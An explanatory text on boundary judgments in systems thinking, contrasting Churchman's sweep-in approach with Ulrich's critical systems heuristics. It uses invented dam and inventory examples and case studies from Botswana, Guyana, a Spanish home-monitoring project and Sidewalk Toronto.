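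Midgley's own writing suggests that the world doesn't conform to the boundaries an inquirer draws. He starts from the premise that everything in the universe is directly or indirectly connected, and he warns that things left outside a boundary may still interact with what is inside and cause surprises. Such surprises couldn't happen if the world conformed to the boundary. He has not fully answered Mingers's request to explain how boundaries relate to the world, but his question about who is doing the studying is still worth asking.

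### A dam and its river basin

In another example with invented numbers, a river carries 5 million tonnes of silt a year to its delta, just enough to replace what the sea washes away. A company builds a dam to supply electricity to a city on the far side of the hills, and the reservoir traps 4 million tonnes a year. At 1.6 tonnes per cubic metre, that is 2.5 million cubic metres a year. Losing that volume evenly across a delta of 500 square kilometres lowers the land by 5 millimetres a year, or 20 centimetres in 40 years.

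The company's model covers the reservoir, the turbines and the power line, and predicts the electricity output accurately. The delta isn't in the model, but it is sinking, and it would go on sinking even if the company, the government and the farmers all agreed that it wasn't part of the system. Checkland and Ulrich can both accept this, since Checkland's claim is about what models are for and Ulrich's is about what people can claim to know. So constructivism can't mean that any boundary is as good as another. If the company says that the dam does no damage downstream, a boundary at the dam wall is wrong for that claim, and a survey of land levels can show it.

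The realist still has to choose what to include. Mingers points out that a boundary holds only for particular interactions, as skin stops light but not X-rays. The river basin seems the natural choice because rain that falls inside the surrounding ridge drains into this river. The basin also has a property as a whole, since the height of a flood at the river mouth depends on whether the tributaries peak together. But the ridge stops only surface water, and electricity can reach the city outside the basin. Families whose valley the reservoir flooded may also have new homes outside it. All these connections are real, but that doesn't settle which ones should count in deciding whether to build the dam.

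A formal definition of a boundary doesn't settle where to draw it either. The philosopher Mario Bunge proposed one that Mingers discusses. Let *S* be the set of the system's components, *E* the set of things in its environment, and *N(x)* the set of things directly linked to *x*. A component *x* is on the boundary if *N(x)* contains members of both *S* and *E*. If the company's works are the system, the reservoir is on the boundary, because the river runs into it. If the basin is the system, the river is inside *S*, and that link no longer puts the reservoir on the boundary. Mingers objects that using the definition requires complete lists of *S* and *E*, and making those lists is the hard part.

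The two sides would probably investigate differently. A hydrologist who follows Mingers might start with an unexplained fact, such as high tides covering fields that used to stay dry. She would consider trapped silt as a possible cause, along with rising seas and groundwater pumping, and measure the silt above and below the dam. If most of it got through, she would drop trapped silt as an explanation. She could discover the harm before the farmers did, and correct a mistake that everyone in the discussion shared.

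Someone following Checkland would bring together the company, the farmers and the government to build models of "a system to supply the city with electricity" and "a system to keep the delta above the sea". They might find that nobody is responsible for getting silt past the dam, and agree to open its lower gates for a few weeks each year, even though the dam would then generate less electricity. But if none of them knew about the silt, they might never think to model the delta.

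Ulrich would also question the hydrologist's map, for example by asking why she measured land levels and not fish catches. Midgley would ask who belongs to the research team. Fishermen on the team might report that a species had disappeared, which a silt gauge would not record.

A team can do all of this without picking one philosophy. After studying how employees work around badly designed information systems, Goede and Goede (2025) draw on critical realism to propose an addition to Ulrich's framework in *Introducing Critical Systems Heuristics 2.0*. At the dam, the order of work can depend on what people disagree about. If the company denies that the delta is sinking, a survey should come before any workshops. If the company accepts the survey but says that protecting the coast is the government's job, more measurements of silt won't settle the argument.

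## Deciding how far an inquiry should reach and where it may stop

If the company includes the delta in its study of the dam, it corrects one omission, but the wider study has a boundary too. The silt may also have fed a beach further along the coast. C. West Churchman thought every study has this problem. He argued that people have to know a change's effects on the whole system to know that it is an improvement, so they can always ask what lies beyond the boundary they have drawn.

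### Churchman's argument from improvement

If *ΔI* is the change in value inside a boundary and *ΔO* is the change outside it, the total change is *ΔI + ΔO*. An analyst who finds that *ΔI* is positive can conclude that the whole has improved only if she also knows that *ΔO* is greater than *−ΔI*. At the chemical store, the loss on the road was larger than the gain inside the fence.

Put this way, the argument requires a little less than complete knowledge, because the analyst only needs to be confident that any loss outside the boundary is smaller than the gain inside it. But she can't be confident of that without looking outside, or relying on somebody who has, and the same question then arises at the new boundary.

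Churchman responded by sweeping more and more of the world into the inquiry. He credited the idea to his teacher, the philosopher E. A. Singer (Jose, 2024, *Cybernetics of the Systems Approach*). Singer saw it as a way to bring concepts and variables from different sciences into one inquiry. Suppose two surveyors measure a 100-metre steel bridge and their results differ by 18 millimetres. If one worked on a cool morning and the other when the steel was 15 degrees warmer, they can explain the difference by adding temperature to their account of length. If their thermometers then disagree, they have to bring in more physics.

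The surveyors know that they have left something out because their readings conflict, but planners often get no such warning. For example, a site manager whose lorries endanger people 30 miles away may never see a figure that conflicts with his own.

Churchman called the resulting mistake the "environmental fallacy". Demanding Change (2013), a blog on systems thinking, defines it as ignoring or failing to understand how a system's environment affects it. *avoiding environmental fallacy with systems thinking* (progrium, 2012) gives the example of the inventor of Novocaine, who kept marketing it to surgeons while dentists were asking for it. He mainly frustrated his own plans. The fallacy seems more serious when the person who commits it gets what he wanted and somebody else is harmed, because he then has little reason to look for the mistake.

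### A stock problem that keeps growing

Stock control was a standard problem in operations research, and Churchman's 1957 textbook covers it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a wholesaler sells hospitals 12,000 boxes of a medicine a year and is deciding whether to order 2,000 or 1,000 at a time. In the simplest model, the yearly cost is

*C = KD/Q + hQ/2*

where *D* is the yearly demand, *Q* the size of an order, *K* the cost of placing one and *h* the cost of keeping one box for a year. The wholesaler places *D/Q* orders and has half an order in stock on average. Here *K* is £100.

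The warehouse manager counts only space and refrigeration, which cost £0.60 a box. On that basis, large orders cost £1,200 a year and small ones £1,500, so he prefers large orders.

The finance director points out that each box costs £18 and that the firm could earn 10% a year on that money, which adds £1.80 to the annual cost of keeping a box. Large orders now cost £3,000 and small ones £2,400, although nothing in the warehouse has changed.

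The hospital pharmacists worry instead about late deliveries. Stock runs low before each delivery, and when one comes late they have to buy the medicine elsewhere at a higher price. This costs them an average of £250 per order, so six large orders a year are again cheaper than twelve small ones, adding £1,500 rather than £3,000.

Then the manufacturer has a bad year and the medicine becomes scarce across the country. A wholesaler that orders 2,000 boxes at a time holds, on average, 500 more than one that orders 1,000. If each box treats one patient, up to 500 people elsewhere may have to wait so that these hospitals are protected against a late delivery.

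| What the analyst counts | Orders of 2,000 | Orders of 1,000 | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse costs | £1,200 | £1,500 | 2,000 |
| All the firm's costs | £3,000 | £2,400 | 1,000 |
| The firm's and the hospitals' costs | £4,500 | £5,400 | 2,000 |
| Patients elsewhere during a shortage | 500 more boxes held back | | Probably 1,000 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but the last row can't be added to the others unless somebody puts a price on a patient's wait. Someone could also argue that a wholesaler's first duty is to its own hospitals. Sweeping in has therefore revealed a disagreement about values as well as some missing costs.

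With these figures the verdict changes every time, which wouldn't happen in most real decisions. Meadows (2015), in *Thinking in Systems*, says that a model need not follow every connection until it includes the whole planet. She draws "clouds" where flows enter or leave a model, and thinks it is usually harmless for births in a population to come from a cloud and deaths to go to one. The wholesaler can't tell from any of the first three rows whether the next one will matter.

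### What a system needs, and who rejects the idea

In *On Inquiring Systems* (1962), Churchman asked whether research could be seen as a system. His book *The Design of Inquiring Systems* (1971) sets out nine conditions that anything must meet to be called a system. It must have a purpose, a measure of performance, and a client whose interests are better served as the measure rises. It must also have components that contribute to performance and an environment that also affects performance. A decision maker must control resources that can change the components. A designer must have ideas that can influence the decision maker, and must intend to serve the client as well as possible. The ninth condition is a guarantee that the designer's intention can eventually be realised.

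In these terms, the warehouse manager and the finance director have the same client, the firm, but include different components in the system. The pharmacists add a second client. The manufacturer's bad year belongs to the environment, which Churchman defined in *The Systems Approach* (1968) as whatever matters to the objective but can't be changed by the decision maker. This test works well for the weather but less well for a late delivery, since the wholesaler might be able to negotiate a better contract and may find it convenient to say that it can't.

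The guarantee is the hardest condition to meet. If the designer wants to improve the whole, and effects outside the boundary can cancel the gains inside it, no guarantee is complete until somebody has examined everything. *Churchman's Theory of Design Integrity* interprets the 1971 book as a theory of a design's wholeness, soundness and virtue, so a design that runs smoothly could presumably still fall short of these qualities.

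Churchman extended the list to twelve "planning categories" in *The Systems Approach and Its Enemies* (1979). He added systems philosophers, the enemies of the systems approach, and significance. Ulrich and Reynolds explain that these are ideas for reflecting on what a systems approach means, rather than categories for mapping a particular system. When Ulrich drew up his own list of twelve, he replaced them with questions about the people a system harms.

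Churchman called politics, morality, religion and aesthetics the enemies of the systems approach. Suppose a company proposes a dam that would benefit a city but flood an inhabited valley. Residents organise to stop it and have no interest in a study of the river basin. A neighbour says that taking people's homes is wrong, whatever the city gains. Some families regard the burial ground as sacred and won't discuss compensation. A painter thinks the valley is beautiful and that this is reason enough to leave it alone. Each would object to having their concern counted as one item in the company's calculation, and none is proposing a better calculation.

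Churchman wanted planners to hear such people, and his motto was to know and love the enemy. He wanted this partly because the planner's own view is limited, however much she has swept in, and people who share her method are unlikely to notice what it misses. He had been working on the use of opposition for years. Churchman (1966) began *Hegelian Inquiring System* by asking what makes an inquiry objective. The title refers to the philosopher G. W. F. Hegel, who held that understanding develops through the conflict of opposed views. In 1968 Churchman wrote that without the contradiction "we allow ourselves to be overwhelmed by the consistent".

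A planner can listen to an objection and still miss its point. If the company sweeps in the families' objection by entering the burial ground in its accounts as a cost of £200,000, it rejects the objection, because the families claimed that no sum would be enough. Churchman doesn't supply a rule for deciding between the families and a city that needs electricity. By hearing the enemies, the planner learns what she would be overriding, but she may still decide to build.

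### The cost of stopping and the cost of going on

Demanding Change complains that systems thinkers often hesitate over a concrete problem because they want to understand the context first, and there is always a larger context. The blog mentions a well-known example from an essay by J. P. Eberhard, in which a client asks a designer for a better doorknob. The designer begins to wonder whether a knob is the best way to open a door, then whether the office needs a door, and eventually whether the client needs an office. Each question is reasonable, but pursuing them delays the new doorknob.

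The delay is more serious at the dam. Suppose the company could start letting silt through its lower gates this year, but a committee first spends four years studying fish, groundwater and the city's demand for electricity. At 5 millimetres a year, the delta sinks another 2 centimetres. This harms the farmers, even if the committee thinks of the delay as caution. Stopping the study early may harm fishermen instead, because a sudden release of muddy water can kill fish, and nobody has counted the fish yet.

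Churchman's own standards count against an inquiry that never ends. According to the University of California, he considered a system incomplete if it left out the implementation of the decisions it proposed, and ethically deficient if it did not better society. A committee that keeps widening its study has implemented nothing. His condition that the problem should stay manageable protects the analyst's understanding, but the farmers may run out of land while the study is still manageable.

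It also matters who decides when the inquiry stops. People who benefit from the present arrangement can always ask for another study, and people who expect to gain from a change can say that enough is known, though either group may be sincere.

### Ulrich's break with Churchman

Ulrich's experience as a policy analyst led him to advise disclosing the boundary instead of always enlarging it. In *Churchman's 'process of unfolding'* (1988), he described the never-ending sweep-in process as "a heroic enterprise". He thought the quality of an analysis depends on how people treat their boundary judgments rather than on what those judgments are. Otherwise, he wrote, the best systems thinker would be "the one who deals with the biggest problems".

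According to Ulrich and Reynolds, Churchman used "unfolding" essentially as another name for sweeping in, while Ulrich uses it to mean uncovering what any account inevitably leaves out. Churchman sought rationality in systems thinking itself, whereas Ulrich seeks it in legitimate discussion and decision-making, which systems thinking can inform but can't replace. Midgley reports that Ulrich also thinks the widest boundary is not always the most rational, because time and resources are limited.

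Ulrich would advise the wholesaler to publish the figures with a note that they cover the firm and its hospitals but omit patients elsewhere. A health ministry could then ask whether that omission is acceptable in a shortage. This would be more honest than pretending to have studied the whole country.

But the analyst can write that note only if she has thought of the patients elsewhere. If she has never looked past the hospitals, she can be completely open about her boundary and still fail to mention the patients who are waiting. So Ulrich's openness depends on some of Churchman's sweeping in. Ulrich and Reynolds partly concede this. They accept the search for a whole view as an ideal, and their own procedure for questioning a boundary requires a thorough analysis of actual and possible consequences for everyone concerned. Taken literally, that is nearly as demanding as Churchman's programme,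 though they add that ordinary knowledge may be enough where consequences are reasonably clear.

Ulrich's approach also weakens the pressure to keep looking. An analyst who stops at the hospitals may feel that the note is enough, whereas under Churchman's approach she would know that her inquiry was incomplete. Churchman's approach has the opposite danger, since people who have swept in a great deal may come to think that they speak for the whole and no longer need to ask anyone.

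Gill (2026), in *An existential phenomenology for ethical systems inquiry*, reads Churchman's heroism more sympathetically. From a study of his writings, she argues that a "heroic mood" is the root of his ethics, and she emphasises the inquirer's experience of a problem and attitude towards it. If she is right, Ulrich's objection that nobody can complete the sweep is somewhat weaker, because an attitude isn't something one completes. Even so, the inquirer must still decide when to stop inquiring and act.

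### Practical rules for stopping

The simplest stopping rule is a deadline. The committee studies the dam until March and then decides on the evidence it has. This limits the harm from delay, and nobody has to judge whether the study is complete. But analysts usually begin with whatever is easiest to measure, so the effects still missing in March will tend to be the hardest to measure. A company that expects an unwelcome finding can also use up the time by supplying its data slowly.

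Another rule is to stop when nothing left out is likely to change the decision. Once the analyst counts the firm and the hospitals, large orders are £900 a year cheaper. If the largest plausible loss from boxes going out of date is 20 boxes at £18, or £360, she can ignore it. This rule directs effort to where it matters, and it is probably the one most analysts would choose. Its weakness is that whoever estimates what lies outside the boundary has a view limited by that boundary. The warehouse manager calculated a £300 advantage for large orders and could have stopped there in good conscience. Small omissions also add up, since three losses of £360 come to £1,080 and would reverse the choice. And if the analyst measures everything in pounds, effects on patients elsewhere will never seem likely to change the decision.

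The analyst can test her estimate by working the problem with two or three quite different boundaries. Midgley argues that exploring several boundaries gives a more comprehensive view than taking any single one for granted. If she would make the same choice under all of them, she has a better reason to stop, though a person working alone may well leave the same thing out every time.

The committee could also stop when it saw fit, but let affected people reopen the inquiry by naming a loss it hadn't counted. Like the surveyors' conflicting readings, their objections would be a signal from outside that the account is incomplete. This fails when people don't know they are affected. A patient waiting for medicine in another region has probably never heard of the wholesaler, and people not yet born can't object. A rival firm may also object just to cause delay. Unless the law already settles how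 far the assessment must reach and who may challenge it, somebody has to decide whose objections count, and that is another boundary judgment.

A company can combine these rules if it can reverse its action. It could open the gates for one season, announce that the study hasn't covered fish, measure the catch and decide again the following year. But if it flooded the valley, the families would lose their homes and the burial ground for good. A longer inquiry is therefore easier to justify before the company builds the dam than before it opens the gates.

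## Mapping a boundary with Ulrich's twelve questions

An analyst can't disclose a boundary judgment that she hasn't noticed. Ulrich offers twelve questions to help people find the judgments behind a claim, whether it is their own or somebody else's. Each question has an "is" form, about what people actually assume when they make the claim, and an "ought" form, about what they should assume. BetterEvaluation therefore counts twenty-four questions in *Critical system heuristics*, its guide for people who evaluate programmes.

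### The questions

The twelve questions fall into four groups, one for each source of influence on a claim. The motivation questions are about where the sense of purpose comes from, the control questions about who holds power and resources, and the knowledge questions about whose experience and expertise people rely on. The legitimacy questions are about the moral basis for expecting outsiders to put up with the consequences. Each group has one question about a role, one about the concern that goes with it, and one about the problem that arises when concerns compete or nobody can fully meet them.

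| | Motivation | Control | Knowledge | Legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role | 1. Beneficiary | 4. Decision-maker | 7. Expert | 10. Witness |
| Concern | 2. Purpose | 5. Resources | 8. Expertise | 11. Emancipation |
| Problem | 3. Measure of improvement | 6. Decision environment | 9. Guarantor | 12. Worldview |

Questions 1 to 9 deal with the involved, and questions 10 to 12 with people who are affected but not involved. One person can hold several roles. For example, a farmer might benefit from a dam and also know more about silt than the company's engineers do. In plain words, the questions are:

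| | "Is" | "Ought" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Beneficiary | Whose interests does the system serve? | Whose interests should it serve? |
| 2. Purpose | What consequences does it have? | What consequences should it have? |
| 3. Measure of improvement | How do people judge whether the consequences, taken together, are an improvement? | How should they judge it? |
| 4. Decision-maker | Who can change the measure of improvement? | Who should be able to change it? |
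| 5. Resources | Which conditions of success do those involved control? | Which should they control? |
| 6. Decision environment | Which conditions of success can the decision-maker not control? | Which should be beyond the decision-maker's control? |
| 7. Expert | Who contributes knowledge and experience? | Who should contribute them? |
| 8. Expertise | What counts as relevant knowledge? | What should count? |
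| 9. Guarantor | What do people rely on to assure them that the improvement will happen? | What should they rely on? |
| 10. Witness | Who speaks for those affected but not involved? | Who should speak for them? |
| 11. Emancipation | What chance do the affected have to reject the assumptions of those involved? | What chance should they have? |
| 12. Worldview | Whose idea of improvement prevails, and how do people reconcile it with others? | Whose ideas should they consider, and how should they reconcile them? |

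Ulrich uses some of these terms more narrowly than usual. He defines the decision-maker as whoever can change the measure of improvement. If head office has told the manager of the chemical store to reduce deaths inside the fence, he may run the whole site and still not be the decision-maker, because he can't add road deaths to the measure. Ulrich also defines purpose by consequences, so if the company's plan moves risk onto the road, the "is" answer should include that even if the plan never mentions it.

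### Four questions that need explaining

Churchman defined a system's environment as whatever the decision-maker can't change. Ulrich's "ought" question about the decision environment is what the decision-maker *should* be unable to change. Ulrich and Reynolds explain that if the people in charge control everything, everyone else depends on their good behaviour, and a system that began with good intentions may continue after it has become harmful or corrupt. The chemical company, for instance, should presumably not control the inspector's salary or the police records of lorry crashes. Ulrich and Reynolds particularly want experts to have some independence, because an expert who depends on the decision-maker can't act as a check on him.

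A guarantor is whatever people rely on to assure them that the improvement will happen. Ulrich's examples include agreement among experts, the involvement of stakeholders, experience and political support. Any of these can be a false guarantor, which reassures people without good reason. Expertise becomes one when it is incomplete, or when experts are too sure of themselves to allow for surprises or other people's views. The store manager's leak detectors may be excellent, but they would be a false guarantor if he relied on them to protect the public from the lorries.

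The witness speaks for people who are affected but not involved, including those who can't speak for themselves. Ulrich and Reynolds also ask on what basis the witness claims to represent them. A councillor elected by the people on the lorry route has a better claim than the company's community relations officer, who may know them just as well but works for the company.

The emancipation question is about whether affected people can free themselves from what Ulrich calls the "premises and promises" of those involved. Suppose the company invites the families on the route to a meeting about delivery times. They can speak freely there, but the company has already assumed that the chemical will travel by road. If they can't question that assumption, they can only choose when the lorries pass. To give a better answer, the company might offer them a right to object before it moves the stock, or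 a claim to compensation.

### How to use the questions

People can start with any question, because the answers depend on one another. For beginners, Ulrich and Reynolds suggest working through the four groups of questions in order, taking the concern first in each group, then the role, then the problem. Beginners would first ask what the purpose is, then whose purpose it is, then how to measure success. They would end with legitimacy, asking how the activity might look coercive from an opposing viewpoint, who could speak for its victims and where people could argue out their differences.

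Changing one answer usually means changing others. If the chemical company decides it should also protect people along the road, it has to add road deaths to its measure of improvement. It then needs advice from somebody who understands lorry crashes, and it may have to share control with the haulier. Ulrich and Reynolds therefore advise against spending much time perfecting the first map.

People often find it easier to begin with the "ought" questions. Talking about hopes helps strangers trust one another, and Ulrich thinks people share ideals more readily than they agree on specific ends and means. Starting with these questions also means that people state their standards before they judge the present situation. The agreement may not last, though. For example, people who all want the public to be safe may disagree once somebody has to pay for a longer route.

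Ulrich distinguishes four uses of the questions and gives each a guiding question:

- **Stating a vision** ("What is our vision?"). People answer only the "ought" questions, which Ulrich calls ideal mapping.
- **Evaluating** ("What is our assessment of the situation?"). They add the "is" answers, which he calls actual mapping, and examine the differences.
- **Reframing** ("What other context might be relevant?"). They answer again from a different reference system. The company might redo its map as if it were responsible for the chemical from the factory where it is made to the plant that uses it.
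- **Challenging** ("Don't you claim too much?"). They put the questions to somebody who hides boundary judgments or tries to impose them, which they can do without being experts.

Ulrich and Reynolds also distinguish boundary reflection from boundary discourse. In boundary reflection, people compare their own "is" and "ought" answers. The store manager might believe that the company should protect the public and then notice that his figures cover only the site. In boundary discourse, people compare their answers with somebody else's. If the manager lists the workforce as beneficiaries on his map and a family lists everybody who lives near the chemical on theirs, they can see why the accident figures never settled their argument. They may then revise their boundaries until they agree on what the issue is, even if they still disagree about what to do.

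In both cases the aim is to expose boundaries. Ulrich and Reynolds call it a frequent misunderstanding to treat the questions as a way of setting the right boundary, because a group that considers the answers settled will stop questioning them. The company still has to choose a boundary to decide where its lorries go tomorrow, and the map doesn't determine which one.

In *Critical Systems Thinking and Design*, Becker gives another reason to look beyond a statement of scope. He thinks the boundaries people normally leave implicit matter more than the visible ones. A project's scope is usually written down, but the rules about who may speak on an issue and what counts as valid knowledge often aren't.

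### Three planning projects in Botswana

Martin Reynolds used the questions to evaluate three projects in Botswana in the 1990s. Most people there lived in the countryside and depended on its land, water and wildlife, while much of the country's wealth came from diamonds. The government and foreign donors were trying out participatory rural appraisal, which uses interviews, drawings and group techniques to bring local people's knowledge into planning. The government was trying to make it a regular part of extension work, the advice and support that officials give to rural communities. Reynolds described this attempt as a pioneering strategy.

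He began with an ideal map, based mainly on background reading and some earlier familiarity with the country. On this map, the purpose was to improve the planning of natural resource use so that it met the needs of vulnerable people, and the measures of improvement were rural poverty and the condition of the land. He then drew a second map showing who actually filled each role.

| Role | Ideal map | Actual map |
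|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary | The rural poor, future generations, non-human nature | Government departments |
| Decision-maker | People who use the communal land | Donor agencies |
| Expert | The same people, with advice from scientists and others | Academic or private consultants |
| Witness | Citizens, for everyone affected | Non-government organisations |

In the ideal map, poor people who use communal land benefit from the planning, make the decisions and supply much of the knowledge. In the actual map, they hold none of the four roles. The departments would have said they were acting for the poor, and Reynolds worked on that assumption. He also assumed that non-government organisations would represent the poor where the government failed to. He recorded both assumptions in his field notes to keep them in check.

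In his ideal map, he also warned the planners against three false guarantors: statistics alone, skilful facilitation alone, and the loudest group alone. For the emancipation question, he wrote that landowners and the diamond industry should be able to challenge the planning, because they were competing for communal land. This gave a hearing to people who would lose under the ideal arrangement, even though they may be quite powerful.

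Reynolds interviewed 78 people connected with the projects. He didn't read the twelve questions out to them. He asked what they saw as their role, their main concerns and the problems they faced, then what they thought about everybody else's. He kept a separate journal for each project and revised the maps as he went, and what he learned about one project sometimes changed how he saw the other two. He sent interim reports to the participants, who could comment in their own words. A closing seminar at the University of Botswana brought together more than 50 people from all three projects. Ulrich and Reynolds summarise his main criticisms of each project:

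- **The Participatory Rural Appraisal Pilot Project** measured success by how many people took part and how many self-help projects they started. The immediate beneficiaries were local officials, who gained skills in running meetings. Reynolds suggested that poor people might gain more from better access to land and control over it, since a large body of evidence linked rural poverty with the fencing of land since the mid-1970s.
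- **The Natural Resource Management Project** counted the community projects it had set up, mainly as a sign that ministries were working together. The main beneficiaries seemed to be the staff who managed those projects. Reynolds asked whether the projects reached the very poor and whether they made people depend on donors.
- **The Botswana Range Inventory and Monitoring Project** served policy advisers who wanted better long-term planning. It sat within a ministry that favoured fencing communal land, and it judged success largely in economic terms. Planners used the knowledge of rural people to check data from sources such as remote sensing. Reynolds doubted that better coordination of this kind would help the poor.

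The measure of improvement was a weak point in all three projects. The number of participants, the number of community projects and the value of farm output could all rise without the poorest people becoming any better off. These are good reasons to doubt the measures, but Reynolds phrased many of them as questions, and his mainly qualitative evaluation doesn't estimate the projects' effect on poverty.

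Ulrich and Reynolds also describe the study as largely "expert-driven". Reynolds drew the ideal map, applied the questions and wrote most of the critique from his own reflection. To compensate, he opened each report with a statement of his values and role, so that readers could judge his standard as well as the projects. People could also answer him through the interim reports and the seminar. He talked informally with people involved in the appraisal events, but his main interviewees were representatives of the four kinds of organisation, so the views of the rural poor probably reached him largely through others.

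### Teaching the questions in Guyana

In a later pilot in the North Rupununi wetlands of Guyana, called ECOSENSUS, Ulrich and Reynolds wanted people to ask the questions for themselves. The wetlands are home to the Makushi Amerindians, who often had no part in decisions about the land, while the government and international companies wanted more timber, gold and fish from it. The main aim of the 18-month project was to develop mapping and discussion software for people planning together at a distance. A further aim was to teach people the twelve questions, or to promote "CSH literacy", as Ulrich and Reynolds call it.

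The team first had to reword the questions. The question about the beneficiary became "Whom do we want to serve?", with a prompt about those the group would ideally serve but realistically couldn't. When the team tested only the wording, people understood the questions in very different ways. People understood the questions better once the team tied them to a purpose, and found it easiest to talk about their vision for the wetlands.

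Eighteen people applied the questions to current land-use plans. When asked who made the decisions, one respondent named the project managers and, to some extent, the field researchers, and added that nobody was collecting water quality data because the testing kit was broken. The answer is useful because it shows how someone without formal authority can influence what everybody else knows.

The questions about legitimacy drew relatively few responses. Ulrich and Reynolds attribute this to the authority of the village elders, which made such questions hard to raise. English was also a second language for most of the respondents. The lack of responses matters because these are the questions that deal with people outside the decision. A facilitator who presses for an answer may help somebody speak, or may impose an outsider's idea of how people should treat their elders.

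Ulrich and Reynolds used the four sources of influence to review their own project. On motivation, they admitted that they had started with software the sponsor expected rather than with what the Makushi needed. They had underestimated the time, staff and internet access required. They also had trouble recording conversations in a form everybody could use, and little opportunity to find out how the project affected third parties. The Makushi took less part than they had hoped, and the project ended before the team finished its online course. The pilot is some evidence that people can learn to use the questions with help, but much weaker evidence that they will keep using them.

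### Microphones in the homes of elderly people

Requirements engineering is the work of settling what software should do, and for whom, before programmers write it. Duboc, McCord and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Requirements Engineering in Practice*, used the twelve questions for this work in HomeSound, a Spanish project to place microphones in the homes of frail elderly people. The software would listen for unusual sounds that might indicate an accident or a change in routine. One researcher, who knew the project but not the method, worked with two others who knew the method. They drew six ideal maps in succession.

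The first came from the researcher's memory of earlier conversations. In it, elderly people were the beneficiaries, greater independence was the purpose, and years spent living alone at home were one measure of improvement. The team thought a fall in distressed calls to carers might serve as a guarantor. After rereading their notes, they added families as beneficiaries and their peace of mind as a purpose.

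They then interviewed a social worker and a psychologist, who said that the system would give people more security but not more independence, since it couldn't meet their physical or emotional needs. The team also concluded that the number of calls was a false guarantor. A woman might stop calling because she feels safe, but she might also have forgotten whom to call.

A philosopher who worked on the ethics of technology asked whether families would visit less if they relied on the microphones, and whether elderly people would lose the right to decide when they wanted help. The team therefore made autonomy a primary aim in the fourth map. For the fifth, a security specialist questioned whether microphones were the right solution, given the risks of having them in a home. The team added a guarantor, the number of vulnerabilities found in repeated security audits. This number could mislead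 people too, because a careless auditor would also find few vulnerabilities.

For the sixth map, the team transferred its answers to Volere, a common template for software requirements. Having to be more concrete, they reclassified two of the project's secondary aims as unrealistic: letting elderly people stay at home longer and reducing the cost of social security. Software could help with parts of these aims, but the project couldn't reasonably promise to achieve them.

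The questions evidently changed what the team was trying to build, and Duboc and colleagues report that the developers had not previously challenged their ideas about safety and independence. It's harder to tell how much came from the questions and how much from talking to a social worker, a psychologist, a philosopher and a security specialist. A good interviewer might have learned much the same without the questions, although they gave the team a reason to look for these people. None of the six maps included the views of the elderly people themselves, which Duboc and colleagues were still working on adding when they wrote the paper.

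Two members of the team, McCord and Becker (2019), also used the questions to study a project from outside. In *Sidewalk and Toronto*, they examined plans by Sidewalk Labs, a company owned by Google's parent, for a "smart city" district on Toronto's waterfront. They compared the project's official "is" answers with its critics' views. The planners promised that 40% of the homes would be affordable, meaning priced below the market rate. Housing advocates generally define affordability by income, with rent below 30% of what a household earns. More than a third of Toronto's residents couldn't afford market rates, and the planners intended half of the affordable homes for middle-income households, which left 20% of all the homes for people on low incomes. The choice of measure changed who would benefit, although the stated beneficiaries were still people "of all income levels".

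### CATWOE and the twelve questions

CATWOE, the soft systems checklist, overlaps with Ulrich's questions, but the entries don't match one to one.

| CATWOE | Closest question | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Beneficiary, witness | CATWOE puts beneficiaries and victims in one entry. Ulrich asks about them separately |
| Actors | Expert, resources | CATWOE asks who does the work. Ulrich asks who supplies the knowledge |
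| Transformation | Purpose | CATWOE names one change. Ulrich asks about all the consequences |
| Worldview | Worldview | CATWOE states one outlook per definition. Ulrich asks how people reconcile several |
| Owner | Decision-maker | The owner can stop the activity. The decision-maker can change the measure of improvement |
| Environment | Decision environment | CATWOE lists what the system takes as given. Ulrich also asks what should be beyond the decision-maker's control |
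| No entry | Measure of improvement | Checkland covers this with his separate measures of performance |
| No entry | Expertise, guarantor | Ulrich asks which knowledge and assurances people rely on, and whether they should |
| No entry | Emancipation | Ulrich asks whether the affected can reject the system's assumptions |

Ulrich's most important additions are the witness and emancipation questions. A writer who uses CATWOE carefully will list prisoners among the victims of a prison, but doesn't have to say who speaks for them. With Ulrich's questions, she also has to ask whether anyone outside the prison hears their complaints, and whether a prisoner can complain without going through an officer. That could reveal the man beaten up in his cell, whom none of the measures in the three prison definitions recorded. But officials who fill in the map by themselves can write "the chaplain" under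 "witness" without looking into it any further.

CATWOE also has the advantage of including a direct question about who carries out the work, which Ulrich's list lacks. A prison officer might appear in a map based on Ulrich's questions as an expert or a resource, or might not appear at all. A group that cares about working conditions would do well to add the question.

Duboc and colleagues seem to go too far when they write that soft systems approaches can't address the marginalisation that arises from unequal power. A practitioner can use the victims entry and Checkland's analysis of politics to look for it. Hutcheson, Morton and Blair (2023) argue more moderately, in *Critical Systems Heuristics: a Systematic Review*, that Ulrich's framework can reveal more about coercion than soft approaches can, because its questions are directly about control and legitimacy.

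Researchers have used Ulrich's framework much less than soft systems methodology. In a database search, Hutcheson, Morton and Blair found 111 documents on Ulrich's framework and 1,250 on soft systems methodology. They think the difficulty of the framework's ideas may be part of the reason. The 77 papers they reviewed came from fields as varied as banking and art conservation, with education the largest. A study of Indonesian beef farming combined the two approaches, adding Ulrich's questions to soft systems methodology because the farmers had so little power in the food system.

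### Typical mistakes

Somebody who reads a finished map can often tell how its makers went wrong.

| Mistake | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Filling in the questions like a form | There are twelve neat answers, and nobody went back to change one |
| Copying official statements into the "is" answers | The "is" and "ought" answers are nearly the same |
| Changing one answer and leaving the rest | The map has new beneficiaries but the old measure of improvement |
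| Counting activity as improvement | The measure rises whenever staff hold another meeting |
| Choosing a witness who depends on the decision-maker | The witness could lose a job by objecting |
| Using Ulrich's terms without translating them | People give the same answer to different questions, or none |
| Leaving out the mapmaker's own "ought" answers | The report criticises a project without saying by whose standard |
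| Treating the map as final | People cite it as a reason not to hear an objection |

McCord and Becker warn against treating the questions as a questionnaire. They call their own table of answers a midpoint that should lead to more questions, and acknowledge that their standpoint limited what they put in it. Ulrich expects the "is" and "ought" answers to differ usually, so a map in which they match is worth checking. The project may be unusually good, but more often the people who filled in the map probably described what they intended.

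These signs can mislead. Silence about legitimacy may mean that the questions are poorly worded, but in Guyana it also reflected respect for the elders. Two people may give the same answer to different questions because one organisation holds both roles.

BetterEvaluation adds that participants need to understand the purpose of the exercise before it starts. A list of disagreements will probably disappoint people who expect a recommendation. The main benefits, such as better communication and more tolerance, are hard to measure. The guide also notes that the questions are easiest to use in an open organisation whose members already support the exercise, but may make more difference elsewhere. In a closed organisation, the person who most needs to hear the answers may also decide whether anyone can ask the questions.

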